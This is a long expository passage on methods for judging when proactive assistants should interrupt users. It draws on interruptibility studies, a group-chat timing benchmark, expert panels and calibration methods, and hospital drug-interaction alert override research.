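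Readers can judge these problems only if researchers describe the wizard in enough detail. Under reporting guidelines that Laurel Riek published in 2012, researchers running wizard studies of human–robot interaction should state, among other things, how many wizards took part, what training they had, what they could perceive and control, and how the study dealt with their errors. Studies of other assistants need this detail too. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* notes, in discussing its simulated reruns, that a human operator's style may have influenced the timing of the original conversations, and that little information about that style is available.

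Studies of interruption also need a record of the moments when the wizard considered speaking but decided against it. SpotMe records its own decisions not to speak, with a reason for each. A wizard could press a key at each such moment and explain the decision afterwards. Researchers could then start with these moments when they ask users about times the assistant stayed silent.

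## Tests of how accurately an onlooker judges the right moment

A wizard who decides when to speak is guessing how another person will take an interruption. Much of the research on proactive assistants relies on such guesses. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of proactive voice assistants in which only five studies used working prototypes and most used wizards. Wizard studies rarely check these guesses against an independent answer. The Lumière experts had no such answer and wrongly believed their guesses had been confirmed.

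A better test is to ask people at known moments how interruptible they are, then see whether onlookers can work out their answers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did this with office workers in the early 2000s.

### Forty observers and four office workers

In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues (2003) put a camera and a microphone in the offices of four university administrators for 14 to 22 working days each and collected 602 hours of recordings. At random times, about twice an hour, a computer asked the worker aloud to rate how open they were to being interrupted at that moment, from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible). The five-point scale let a busy person answer by holding up fingers.

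The team obtained 672 ratings, of which 32 percent were 5s. In 54 cases, a quarter of the 5s, the worker was in the room but did not respond, usually because they were on the phone or with a visitor, and the researchers counted the silence as a 5. Leaving these cases out made very little difference to their later results.

Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005) report the test of onlookers in a longer article, also called *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*. They paid 40 people, mostly students, to watch clips that ended just before a prompt and guess the worker's rating. None recognised the workers. Each observer judged 60 moments, some from 15-second clips and some from 30-second clips, and could replay them. The researchers told the observers to imagine walking into the office and assessing the person before deciding whether to interrupt.

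The observers guessed the exact rating 738 times out of 2,400, or 30.7 percent. Always guessing 5 would have been right 29.4 percent of the time, and the difference is not statistically significant. This scoring is harsh, because a guess of 3 counts as a complete miss when the worker answered 4. The workers also used the scale differently from one another, in ways a stranger could not know. One answered 1 at almost a third of the prompts, and another did so at only 7 percent.

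The observers were better at telling a 5 from any other rating. They were right 76.9 percent of the time, while always answering "not a 5" would have been right 70.6 percent of the time. The difference is significant, but it is only about a fifth of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Onlookers can therefore recognise some of the worst moments to interrupt, but this experiment gives little reason to trust their ranking of the rest. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that a system should focus on avoiding the worst moments and approach people tentatively at other times.

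The observers rated the worker as more interruptible than the worker had said in 50.5 percent of cases, and as less interruptible in 18.7 percent. Part of this imbalance arose because the workers so often answered 5, the least interruptible rating. Random guesses spread evenly across the five ratings would have overestimated interruptibility in about 48 percent of cases and underestimated it in 32 percent. But the observers' imbalance was larger than that. Fogarty and colleagues suggest self-interest as a possible reason, since people who want to interrupt may be inclined to see others as available. They propose repeating the experiment with observers who play an assistant controlling access to the worker.

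If self-interest is the reason, wizards should be prone to the same bias. A wizard often has a useful message ready and wants to send it. In the story-writing study, the researchers also reminded wizards who sent too few messages. A team could test for this bias by asking one person to suggest interruptions and another to protect the user's time, then comparing both people's judgments with the user's ratings.

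Observers were no more accurate with the longer clips. Confidence did not predict accuracy either. Observers who said at the end that they were very confident in their judgements did slightly worse than those who were less sure, though the difference could easily be chance. The researchers asked about confidence only once, for the whole session, so an observer's surest guesses may still have been better than their least sure ones. But a team choosing wizards or experts should not assume that the most confident people are the best judges.

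Avrahami, Fogarty and Hudson (2007) found that a closed office door significantly affected onlookers' estimates of how interruptible someone was, but had no effect on how interruptible the people inside said they were. Several onlookers who rely on the door could therefore agree that someone should be left alone and all be wrong.

A good wizard might do better than these observers. A colleague would know the worker's habits, and a wizard can often see the user's screen, which the office camera did not capture. People also adjust as they approach someone, for example by noticing whether the person looks up or carries on working. Fogarty and colleagues think this is why people manage in everyday life with first impressions that are only 77 percent accurate. A wizard who sends a message all at once cannot adjust in this way.

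Even a well-informed wizard can't see the user's thinking. Khan and colleagues report that one person who tried SpotMe valued a comment because it confirmed that their thinking was on the right track. An onlooker could easily have considered the comment redundant.

The workers' ratings are also an imperfect standard because they describe the person's state but not what the interruption is about. Hudson and colleagues made this simplification deliberately. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, a 2026 study of proactive assistants, summarises research on phone notifications in which how receptive people were also depended on the message's content and source. Someone who answers 5 may still welcome a warning that they are about to send a file to the wrong client.

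*Understanding How the Projection of Availability State Impacts the Reception of Incoming Communication* (Teevan and Hehmeyer, 2013) analysed 103,962 calls on a workplace system that showed callers whether someone seemed busy. People were significantly more likely to answer when the system showed them as busy, perhaps because callers who saw the warning rang only about important things. Even a study that predicted interruptibility perfectly would not have predicted whether people would answer.

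### People in place of sensors

Hudson and colleagues also used human observation, more successfully, to learn which sensors a computer would need to estimate interruptibility. To avoid building sensors that might prove useless, they first hired students to act as the sensors. The students watched the five minutes before each prompt and noted, for every 15 seconds, which of 23 things were true, such as whether the worker was on the phone, writing or talking to a guest. This is an unusual kind of Wizard of Oz study because the hidden people report what they see and have no say in when to interrupt. When a second student recoded a random 5 percent of the material, the two records agreed 93.4 percent of the time.

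The researchers then trained statistical models to predict the workers' ratings from these records. In the 2003 paper, several models could tell a 5 from other ratings with about 78 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 68 percent. (The observers' baseline was higher because they saw only 587 of the 672 moments.) In 2005 the best model, a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, reached 82.4 percent. Knowing only whether anybody in the office was talking was enough to reach 75.9 percent, almost the same as the observers. On the five-point scale, where the observers had done no better than chance, the best model was right 51.5 percent of the time.

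The comparison favored the models. The researchers trained each model on 90 percent of the ratings and tested it on the remaining 10 percent, so it had learned how these four people answered. The observers were never told whether their guesses were right. The models could also use events from up to five minutes earlier, while the observers had at most 30 seconds of history. The researchers also chose the decision tree's ten features from almost 500 for making it most accurate, which may have inflated its measured accuracy. With the same feedback and history, people might have done as well as the models.

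A few visible facts, calibrated against people's own ratings of how interruptible they were, predicted those ratings better than a stranger's overall impression did. A wizard usually both observes the user and judges the moment, but a design team can separate these tasks. The wizard, or someone watching the recording, notes observable events such as talking, typing or switching windows. Users rate their own interruptibility at random moments, and the team learns from the data how the events relate to the ratings. This also gives the team a rule that software could follow, unlike a wizard's impression that the moment seemed right.

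Fogarty, Hudson and Lai (2004), in *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, replaced the students with real sensors and studied ten people at a corporate research laboratory. Their model reached 79.5 percent accuracy on 975 ratings, against a baseline of 70.1 percent. But the workers gave a rating of 5, the least interruptible, at 292 moments, and the model recognised only 135 of them. An assistant that interrupted whenever the model did not predict a 5 would have interrupted at the other 157, more than half of these moments.

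Designers can make a model more cautious if an unwanted interruption is worse than a missed moment. Hudson and colleagues tuned a model this way, and it avoided unwanted interruptions in 90 percent of its predictions while its overall accuracy fell only to 75 percent. They could do this because they had the workers' ratings. A team with only a wizard's choices could make its rule interrupt less often, but wouldn't know which interruptions it was right to remove.

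### Onlookers who agree with one another

Many studies have no ratings from the person observed and rely on agreement between onlookers, which varies with what they are judging. In *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) recorded six people editing documents, manipulating images or programming on their own computers, and asked 24 observers to mark breakpoints, the moments when one meaningful unit of work ended and another began. The observers marked 3,074 breakpoints, and the researchers treated those with high agreement as the true ones.

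Earlier experiments had shown that interruptions are less disruptive at breakpoints, so these are plausible moments for an assistant to speak. Breakpoints are also easier to see than willingness to be interrupted, because they often involve a visible change such as saving a file or opening another program. But Iqbal and Bailey kept the points of high agreement, which left out the cases that observers found difficult. Observers can also agree that a writer has finished a paragraph without knowing whether the writer wants help. Iqbal and Bailey estimate that a message arriving just after a minor breakpoint would have to wait about two minutes for the next minor one and about seven for a major one, by which time a comment on the paragraph may be useless.

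Agreement can be much lower when people judge directly whether to intervene. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same written criteria to decide when someone should intervene in an autonomous AI agent's work. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the same 56 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. The study is small and concerns interrupting software, so it provides little evidence about how users feel, but it shows that people can apply the same written criteria with very different thresholds.

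It also shows why raw agreement is a poor measure when most moments call for silence. The two annotators who agreed most made the same choice on 48 of the 56 actions (86 percent), but 45 of those were actions neither had flagged. Their chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, was only 0.35. Another pair made the same choice 62.5 percent of the time without flagging any of the same actions.

### Placing messages in a group chat

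The office studies examined whether a person was interruptible, without specifying the interruption. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the message and asked when it should appear. For their benchmark, PITCH, 89 people held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, either discussing a research topic or planning a trip or an event.

After chatting for 15 to 25 minutes, the participants read the transcript and wrote factual messages that an assistant could have contributed, such as the price of a hotel or a relevant study. They could use a search tool and AI drafting help. They wrote 384 messages, with a median length of 67 words, compared with 10 words for a chat turn. For each message, the writer and the other members of the group each marked the ideal turn and the range of acceptable turns, or said that the message should not appear at all.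 They then saw each other's choices and could revise their own.

Everyone in the group chose the same ideal turn for only 30 percent of the messages, but for 77 percent there was at least one turn that everyone found acceptable. An individual's acceptable range typically covered about six turns, and the range that a whole group shared, where there was one, covered three.

Some of this agreement arose in the last stage, when participants saw the others' choices. Their ideal turn matched that of another group member 31 percent of the time on average before this stage and 41 percent afterwards. The chance that it fell within another member's acceptable range rose from 68 to 76 percent. The change was modest, since participants kept their original ideal turn in 85 percent of the judgements they revisited, but a study that reports only the final figures overstates how much people agreed independently.

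These participants are better judges than the office observers in one respect, because they took part in the conversation and know what they wanted from it. Their disagreement is therefore evidence about the task itself. If people in the same chat cannot agree on the ideal turn, a wizard who misses one person's ideal turn has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Judging live and judging in hindsight

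Wang and colleagues used the participants' choices to test 15 language models in 28 configurations. In one condition, a model read the whole conversation and picked the best turn for each message, much as an expert would when reviewing a transcript. In another, the model saw the conversation one turn at a time, like a wizard, and had to decide at each turn whether to send the message. It could not take back a message it had sent.

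The models picked a turn that at least one participant considered ideal 57.8 percent of the time when they could see the whole conversation, but only 19.0 percent of the time when deciding live. The proportion of messages that fell within at least one participant's acceptable range dropped from 92.7 to 50.5 percent. Nearly all the live mistakes were messages sent too early. The models sent 46.4 percent of live messages before anyone's acceptable range had begun, and only 1 percent after every range had ended.

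Judging live is harder partly because the judge has many chances to speak too soon. Suppose the acceptable range begins after 20 turns, and at each of those turns the judge has a 3 percent chance of wrongly deciding to speak. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of staying silent through all 20 turns is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent, so the judge will speak too early about 46 percent of the time.

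The models also seemed to send messages because they were relevant, without weighing whether a later turn would be better. Wang and colleagues had another model classify the models' stated reasons for sending a message. About 93 percent of the reasons were only about the message's relevance to the current turn, and 0.14 percent involved whether to wait for a better turn. A wizard can make the same mistake when a useful thought comes to mind and the topic seems to fit.

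The drop from 57.8 to 19.0 percent may reflect both the loss of later turns and a change in the form of the decision. A model that sees the whole transcript can compare all the turns and choose one, while the live model makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. Letting the models see the next five turns raised their live score only to 22.4 percent, which suggests that the form of the decision matters. Wang and colleagues say that trying different instructions would help to separate the two effects.

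Outsiders recruited online also made the live decisions, with a bonus for placing messages in an acceptable range. They matched a participant's ideal turn 23.7 percent of the time and were too early 39.7 percent of the time. They scored slightly higher than the average model but lower than the best configuration, which scored 32.8 percent. The paper gives the number of outsiders' placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another. Even with the larger number, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the outsiders' score runs from 19 to 28 percent, so their lead over the average model is uncertain. Nobody tested the outsiders with the whole transcript, so the experiment does not measure how much hindsight helps people.

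A sensible precaution in expert reviews is to reveal the transcript one turn at a time and record each decision before showing the next turn. The experts can then read the whole conversation and judge it again. Where the two judgements differ, the later one may depend on information a working assistant would not have. *ProACT* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group work, asked reviewers whether an agent should intervene now, given only the conversation so far. It still treats their answers as reference labels, not as absolute truth.

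Wizards judge the moment live, so their main risk is speaking too soon. A study could give them a "wait" button and ask them afterwards whether a later moment would have been better. Their answers would help to distinguish wizards who misread the situation from those who read it correctly but were impatient, though the answers would not show what users wanted.

### Several right moments

The PITCH participants sometimes disagreed because a message had more than one good place. Some participants placed a message suggesting snacks where the group first mentioned food, and others placed it much later, when the group returned to the subject. If two people choose turns 12 and 32, the average is turn 22, which neither wanted. A majority vote would discard one of two reasonable choices. Treating a single turn as correct would also penalise an assistant for choosing the other one.

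It is therefore fairer to score an assistant against a set of acceptable moments, although a larger set makes success easier. A randomly chosen turn fell within at least one participant's acceptable range 25.5 percent of the time, so the live models' score of 50.5 percent is less impressive than it looks. A stricter test is whether a turn was acceptable to every participant. Among the 296 messages for which such a turn existed, random choices passed this test 7.6 percent of the time and the live models 24.2 percent. A group assistant should probably aim for the stricter standard, since everyone in the chat has to put up with the interruption.

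A range can also show why a moment is acceptable. *FLUID* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that guide people through practical tasks, records three points in time for each unprompted intervention: when the first signs of a need appear, when there is enough evidence to be sure, and when help stops being useful. Annotators can use hindsight to find the need while recording when a live assistant could have known about it. An assistant that speaks between the first and second points may be right, but it is taking a risk. If the evidence becomes sufficient only after help has stopped being useful, a live assistant cannot wait until it is sure and still help in time.

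PITCH provides less evidence about when an assistant should stay silent. Participants wrote messages they thought would be useful, and only 4 percent of the judgements were that a message should not appear at all. More importantly, nobody received a message during the conversation. A participant who finds a 67-word message acceptable when reading a transcript might have found it annoying while typing a reply. The message would also have changed what people said next, so the later turns in the transcript might not have happened. The benchmark supports claims about plausible moments to interrupt and about agreement between the participants, but it cannot establish that they would have accepted the interruption.

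### Scoring the timing by its consequences

Andrist and colleagues argue that even a sound set of acceptable moments can produce misleading scores. They used recordings of people who wore a mixed-reality headset while an assistant guided them through physical tasks, such as making a badge or mixing a drink. This assistant waited for the person to ask for the next step. The researchers tested whether AI models could recognise when a step was complete, so that an assistant could move on without being asked.

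The most accurate method was to give Gemini 3.1 Pro a video of the step so far and check once a second whether it classified the step as complete. Its answers were right 82.6 percent of the time. But an assistant moves on at the first "yes", and a correct answer a second later can't undo the interruption. With this method, it would have moved on at the wrong time in 47.9 percent of the 1,179 steps. A small chance of error at each turn added up in the same way in the group chats.

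Andrist and colleagues propose two measures that better reflect the consequences: the percentage of steps in which the assistant would move on while the objects were not in the correct state, and the percentage of the available time it would save. If someone finishes a step correctly and waits ten seconds before asking for the next, an assistant that speaks after 1.5 seconds saves 8.5 seconds, or 85 percent. Speaking after nine seconds would also count as correct but would save only 10 percent.

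A different method looked better on these measures. The researchers asked Gemini to estimate how long the step would take, and to check again when that time was up. This saved 31.9 percent of the available time, compared with 45.3 percent for the video, but reduced the wrongly timed instructions from 47.9 to 11.0 percent. Checking less often gives a model fewer chances to speak too soon, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because two other models made far more mistakes with the same method. The choice between the methods depends on how much harm a premature instruction would do. Someone mixing a drink can often recover, but being told too early to start a machine could be dangerous.

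These measures could also be useful in wizard studies. Along with the percentage of interventions that users took up, researchers could report how long after a problem the wizard spoke, how much time was left for the help to be useful, and how often the wizard interrupted work that was going well.

These tests still depend on someone deciding when a step was complete. Two of the researchers did this from the recordings, using later events to interpret earlier ones. When they couldn't see whether the mint for a drink had been crushed enough, they trusted the person making it and marked the step as complete when the crushing stopped. That is reasonable in hindsight, but an assistant watching live can't tell at once whether the person has finished or only paused.

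The researchers did not test the assistant with live users, because they expected its frequent mistakes to frustrate people and obscure the effect of good timing. The time saved is therefore an estimate of what people could have gained by following each well-timed instruction immediately. Some might have wanted those few seconds to check their work.

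## Expert workshops and expert panels

The office observers and the group-chat participants judged real moments, such as a phone call or a conversation about hotels. Workshop experts usually discuss an assistant that nobody has built, helping a user who is not present. But they have time to think and argue, and they may know about risks or legal duties that a wizard or a user would not think of.

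### How a discussion becomes a rule

The organisers' choice of experts affects which issues come up in a workshop. Interface designers will probably talk about wording and layout, while an employment lawyer may ask whether an employer can see what the assistant has detected about its staff.

The organisers then present scenarios or ask the experts to propose some. A scenario usually states facts that a working assistant would have to guess. If it describes a woman who has forgotten a deadline, the experts can debate how to remind her, but software would first have to work out whether she had forgotten it or was ignoring it on purpose. In Horvitz's threshold, this sets the probability of need at 100 percent. Interrupting then looks worthwhile whenever the help has any benefit, so experts who reason from scenarios may favour interrupting too often.

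Debate among experts can expose bad ideas quickly. It can also hide disagreement, because a junior member may not want to contradict a senior one, and the organisers may mistake their silence for agreement.

Afterwards, researchers usually carry out a thematic analysis, in which they transcribe the discussion, label passages with short codes, group the codes into themes, and reread the transcript to check that the themes fit. If an expert says that an assistant should not suggest a trip to the gym to someone who is late for a meeting, a researcher might code this as "time pressure", group it under "sensitivity to context", and end up with the guideline that suggestions should suit the user's context. Designers could use the original remark to keep an assistant quiet in one recognisable case, but they can't use the guideline to decide any of the far more numerous cases it covers. Microsoft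 similarly advises designers to time interruptions "based on the user's current task and environment".

Some workshops also produce a diagram of the interaction, in which the assistant makes a suggestion, the user asks why, and the assistant explains. Somebody still has to specify what the software must detect before it makes the suggestion to turn the diagram into an interruption rule. If a programmer does this after the workshop, the experts have not endorsed the timing.

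### An expert discussion of time management

*Voicing Suggestions and Enabling Reflection* (Jeromela and Conlan, 2023) reports a discussion among experts from several disciplines about proactive assistants that help people manage their time. The experts proposed and debated scenarios, listed desirable features and constraints, considered what the assistant should know about its user, and charted how the two should interact. *Scrutability of Proactive Intelligent Personal Assistants* (Jeromela, 2026) explains that Jeromela had prepared for the discussion by reanalysing data from earlier studies of why people do not use assistants and what they expect from future ones.

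When discussing suggestions, the experts considered how an assistant might encourage people to reflect on their habits, help with a task over a long period, and choose between speech and other ways of communicating. To encourage reflection when someone keeps postponing a report, for instance, the assistant might ask why instead of moving it to Friday again. The experts also discussed what would make people willing to use such an assistant.

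The experts considered explanation and control especially important. They thought users should be able to inspect the profile the assistant uses to personalise its help, and get an adequate explanation of it. They proposed an onboarding process in which new users learn what the assistant can do and set limits on it, so that their expectations match its real abilities. They also wanted each permission to use data tied explicitly to a function of the assistant, according to ADAPT Centre's *ADAPT and CRT AI Researcher presents proactive intelligent personal assistants* (2023). A user could then let the assistant read their calendar for reminders without also letting it use the calendar to judge how hard they work.

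Almost all of this advice is about how an assistant should interrupt. Jeromela and Conlan do not list when to interrupt among their themes. Help over a long period implies that the assistant will return to the user several times, but it does not determine when. A team could follow the experts' advice closely and build an assistant that explains itself well but still interrupts at the wrong times.

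The advice may still affect timing indirectly. If users can easily correct or silence an assistant, an unwanted suggestion does less harm, so the threshold for speaking falls. In the earlier example with a benefit of 4, reducing the harm from 3 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.43 to 0.20. Only evidence from users can show whether better controls reduce the harm that much.

Jeromela later built the experts' ideas into a calendar assistant, SIPA4TM. People thought aloud while using it and then discussed it in focus groups, and Jeromela used the results to write principles for letting users understand and control such assistants. This tested whether the experts' ideas about control make sense to users, but it didn't test timing. Thinking aloud would be a poor way to test timing, because people who are describing an assistant are already paying attention to it. Satori's designers went further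 and ran experiments on their augmented-reality assistant, which they had based partly on expert advice.

The discussion therefore supports the claim that certain kinds of time-management help are plausible. It does not show that the experts would agree on particular moments, because nobody asked them to judge the same moments separately. Users' responses may also vary. In a separate study, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people a planning agent that started regular check-ins for 14 days. Participants accepted some suggestions, negotiated others, and at times resisted the agent or stopped engaging with it.

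### Agreement and calibration

Organisers who want more definite results than a list of themes can use the Delphi method, in which experts answer repeated anonymous questionnaires. After each round, the experts receive a summary of the answers and the reasons given for them, and can revise their own answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the group reaches an agreed level of consensus. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. But experts may revise an answer because they read a good argument or because they noticed that they were in the minority, and organisers can't tell which from the final figures.

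*Developing consensus on hospital prescribing indicators of potential harms amenable to decision support* (2014) defines consensus as the proportion of participants whose risk score fell in the same category as the median, and an item needed 80 percent to pass. The panel identified 80 prescribing errors as high or extreme risk. The researchers describe the resulting list as a "standardized, validated tool", but the experts' agreement does not establish how often the errors harm patients.

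Experts can agree and still be badly calibrated. Experts are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that events they call 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that users will welcome each of 20 planned interruptions. Four say 80 percent for every interruption, and the fifth says 40 percent. Four of the five estimates fall in the same category as the median, so the group meets the 80 percent standard for consensus. The team then builds the assistant, and users welcome eight of the 20 interruptions, or 40 percent.

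If wanted help scores 1 and an unwanted interruption scores −1, the majority expected an average score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per interruption. The actual average was 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Another Delphi round might have made the panel's estimate worse by persuading the fifth expert to agree with the majority. But the fifth expert gives little guidance on timing, because an estimate of 40 percent every time doesn't distinguish the eight good moments from the twelve bad ones.

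Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that scores experts on accuracy and precision. He described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. For each quantity the organisers ask about, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of lying below these figures. Some questions, called seed questions, have answers that the organisers know or will soon learn.

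With 20 seed questions, about one true value should fall below a perfectly calibrated expert's low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. The calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would deviate from this pattern by chance at least as much as the expert being scored. An expert with counts of 1, 10, 8 and 1 scores about 0.97. An expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001, because half the true values fell outside ranges that should have held 90 percent of them.

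A second score, for information, is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can avoid surprises by giving very wide ones. The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can give zero weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. They then use the weights to combine the experts' estimates for the questions whose answers are unknown.

For interruption, a seed question could be how often the office workers in Hudson and colleagues' study gave the least interruptible rating (32 percent). The target question might be what percentage of programmers who have stopped typing for 30 seconds would welcome an offer of help. The seeds have to resemble the target, because an expert who is good at predicting office workers may be bad at predicting programmers. Cooke's method also can't settle how much an unwanted interruption matters compared with a missed chance to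 help, because that is a value judgment with no known answer to test experts against.

### A panel that chose when to interrupt doctors

Hospital prescribing software offers an unusual chance to compare expert advice with how people responded when interrupted. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and may warn of a dangerous interaction. Some warnings appear on the screen without interrupting the doctor. Others interrupt, and the doctor can accept the warning by changing the order or override it by carrying on. Warnings called hard stops block the order.

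Expert panels have long chosen which drug interactions deserve a warning. *Identification of serious drug-drug interactions* (Malone, Abarca and colleagues) describes a panel that compiled a list for pharmacy computers in the United States in 2001. *High-priority drug-drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues, 2012) describes a panel for hospital and clinic records that included makers of drug databases and record systems, developers from academic hospitals, and agencies involved in regulating medicines. The panel considered 31 high-risk interactions and approved 15 for which every record system should issue a warning. Each interaction covers one or two classes of drugs, so the 15 entries cover hundreds of drug pairs.

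The panel considered how serious the consequences were, how probable they were according to published evidence, whether the doctor could use another drug or monitor the patient, and what made some patients more vulnerable. A related paper, *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions*, lists the five criteria the panel considered most important: severity, probability, clinical implications, patient characteristics and the quality of the evidence. These help to estimate the benefit of a warning but not its burden on a busy doctor, which Horvitz's threshold also depends on. The panel also noted that drug databases overlap little in which interactions they list as significant, and that local experts often disagree about which are critical.

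Not all hospitals followed the list. For *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records*, McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues (2016) entered simulated orders into 19 American systems. The systems produced alerts for 69 percent of the high-priority pairs tested, with individual systems ranging from 4 to 14 of the 15 pairs.

Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues (2018), in *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions*, counted overrides of alerts for the 15 interactions in five systems. The table leaves out hard stops, which are alerts that doctors could not override.

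| System | Alerts that doctors could override | Overridden | Share of overrides from one interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 215 | 74.9% | 93.2% |
| Boston, inpatient | 3,740 | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| Boston, outpatient | 6,873 | 56.7% | 96.2% |
| Seoul | 43 | 76.7% | 81.8% |
| Birmingham (UK) | 18 | 83.3% | 73.3% |

Outside Birmingham, the interaction in the last column is between statins, which lower cholesterol, and drugs that can slow their breakdown. In Brussels it accounts for about 150 of the 161 overrides, leaving about 11 for all other interactions over three years. The override rates therefore mostly measure how doctors responded to one entry on the list and are little guide to how they responded to the rest. Birmingham's rate is also very uncertain because it is based on 18 alerts, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 61 to 94 percent.

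Most of these data come from 2009 to 2011, before the panel published its list, so the hospitals had chosen their own alerts. The list's 15 entries cover 742 individual drug pairs. The Brussels database contained 619 of them, but the hospital had switched on alerts for only 52.

Another panel listed 33 interactions that should not interrupt the doctor, which makes a rough test of predictive validity possible. If the panels' priorities predict which alerts doctors accept, doctors should override high-priority alerts less often than low-priority ones. In the Boston outpatient system they did, overriding 56.7 percent of high-priority alerts and 66.7 percent of low-priority ones. In the inpatient system they overrode 80.2 percent of high-priority alerts and only 57.9 percent of low-priority ones. The comparison is unfair to the panels in one respect, because Boston had turned many of the worst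 pairs into hard stops, which removed them from the count. The inpatient system also produced only 38 interruptive low-priority alerts. Still, these figures are weak evidence that a panel's ranking of danger predicts how doctors will respond.

### Doctors who override an alert for good reason

A doctor may be right to override a warning that two drugs interact, for instance because the patient has taken both safely for years. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied primary care practices where doctors had accepted 40 percent of 24,849 alerts. They reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2 percent of them appropriate.

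Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, examined 16,011 alerts at an academic health centre and found that providers overrode 95.7 percent of them. Providers also overrode 87.3 percent of alerts for the highest-severity interactions, which had formerly been hard stops. Reviewers judged only one of those 193 highest-severity overrides appropriate, compared with 68.7 percent of a sample of 371 other overrides.

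The study's overall figure of 45.4 percent overrepresents the highest-severity overrides, because the reviewers examined all of those but only a small sample of the rest. If that sample was representative, about 68 percent of all overrides were appropriate.

Edrees and colleagues also followed up on patients who received the drugs and found that harmful drug events followed 9.4 percent of the inappropriate overrides and 4.3 percent of the appropriate ones. This is some evidence that heeding the right warnings leaves patients better off, although the patients in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

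Judgements of appropriateness are expert opinions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that reviewers agreed closely, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97. Yet the proportion of drug-interaction overrides they considered appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 percent across studies. Some of this variation is natural because the studies covered different alerts and hospitals. But two reviewers who apply the same strict or lenient criteria will agree whether or not the criteria are sound.

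Some doctors override an alert but say they will follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports 6,551 overrides of 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital. The most common reason, given for 33 percent of overrides, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended. The reason for another 27.1 percent was that the doctor would adjust the dose as recommended. The acceptance rate is about 8 percent if only changed orders count, and 63 percent if these stated intentions count too.

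Doctors may not keep such promises, but an override can lead to action. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, doctors who had overridden warnings about heart rhythm often went on to monitor the patient. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, 88.4 percent of survey respondents called their alerts moderately to very useful, even though physicians overrode most of them.

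### The same warning at a different moment

A panel can also be right about a danger while the hospital delivers the warning badly. In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its outpatient record system. The old software showed a warning as soon as the doctor selected a drug and blocked the most dangerous drug pairs. The new software waited until the doctor was signing the orders, showed all the warnings together, and let the doctor dismiss them with one click. It also produced about 11 drug interaction alerts per 100 orders, up from 2.

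Doctors accepted 31.7 percent of warnings about taking the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin under the old system and 17.9 percent under the new one, although the danger was the same. The hospital later switched off the least severe alerts and halved the number of interruptions, but acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1 to 12.7 percent. The number of alerts can therefore explain only part of the fall. Doctors may also be less willing to change an order when they are about to sign it, because they have already done the work of writing it. The hospital changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the later timing.

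Making doctors comply does not fully solve the problem either. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a trial in which Brian Strom and colleagues tested a warning about combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom called it one of the very few interactions "that have been shown to matter". The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the usual procedure, which involved a pharmacist, or an alert that blocked the order unless they confirmed it through a deliberately inconvenient process. The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the benefit of the new alert seemed obvious.

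The desired response was for the clinician not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. The new alert produced this response 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.5 percent for the usual procedure. But the board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the new alert's group had been late in receiving a drug they needed, though none came to harm. A delay to necessary treatment would have counted as a success in the trial. Everyone had agreed that the interaction was dangerous, and most clinicians complied with the interruption, but this did not ensure that every patient was better off.

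The override studies are evidence against the claim that expert panels can predict whether doctors will immediately accept an alert. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that the listed interactions are dangerous, because that claim rests on medical evidence, which a doctor cannot disprove by overriding an alert.

### Rare harms and duties to other people

A doctor's own experience is a poor guide to rare harms. Suppose a combination of drugs seriously injures one patient in 100. A doctor who prescribes it 100 times has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing an injury, and may conclude that a warning about the combination is wrong. Few doctors could learn from their own patients that tranylcypromine, an antidepressant, can cause a possibly fatal rise in blood pressure when taken with the cancer drug procarbazine, an interaction that Cornu and colleagues mention. A panel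 can draw on case reports from many hospitals.

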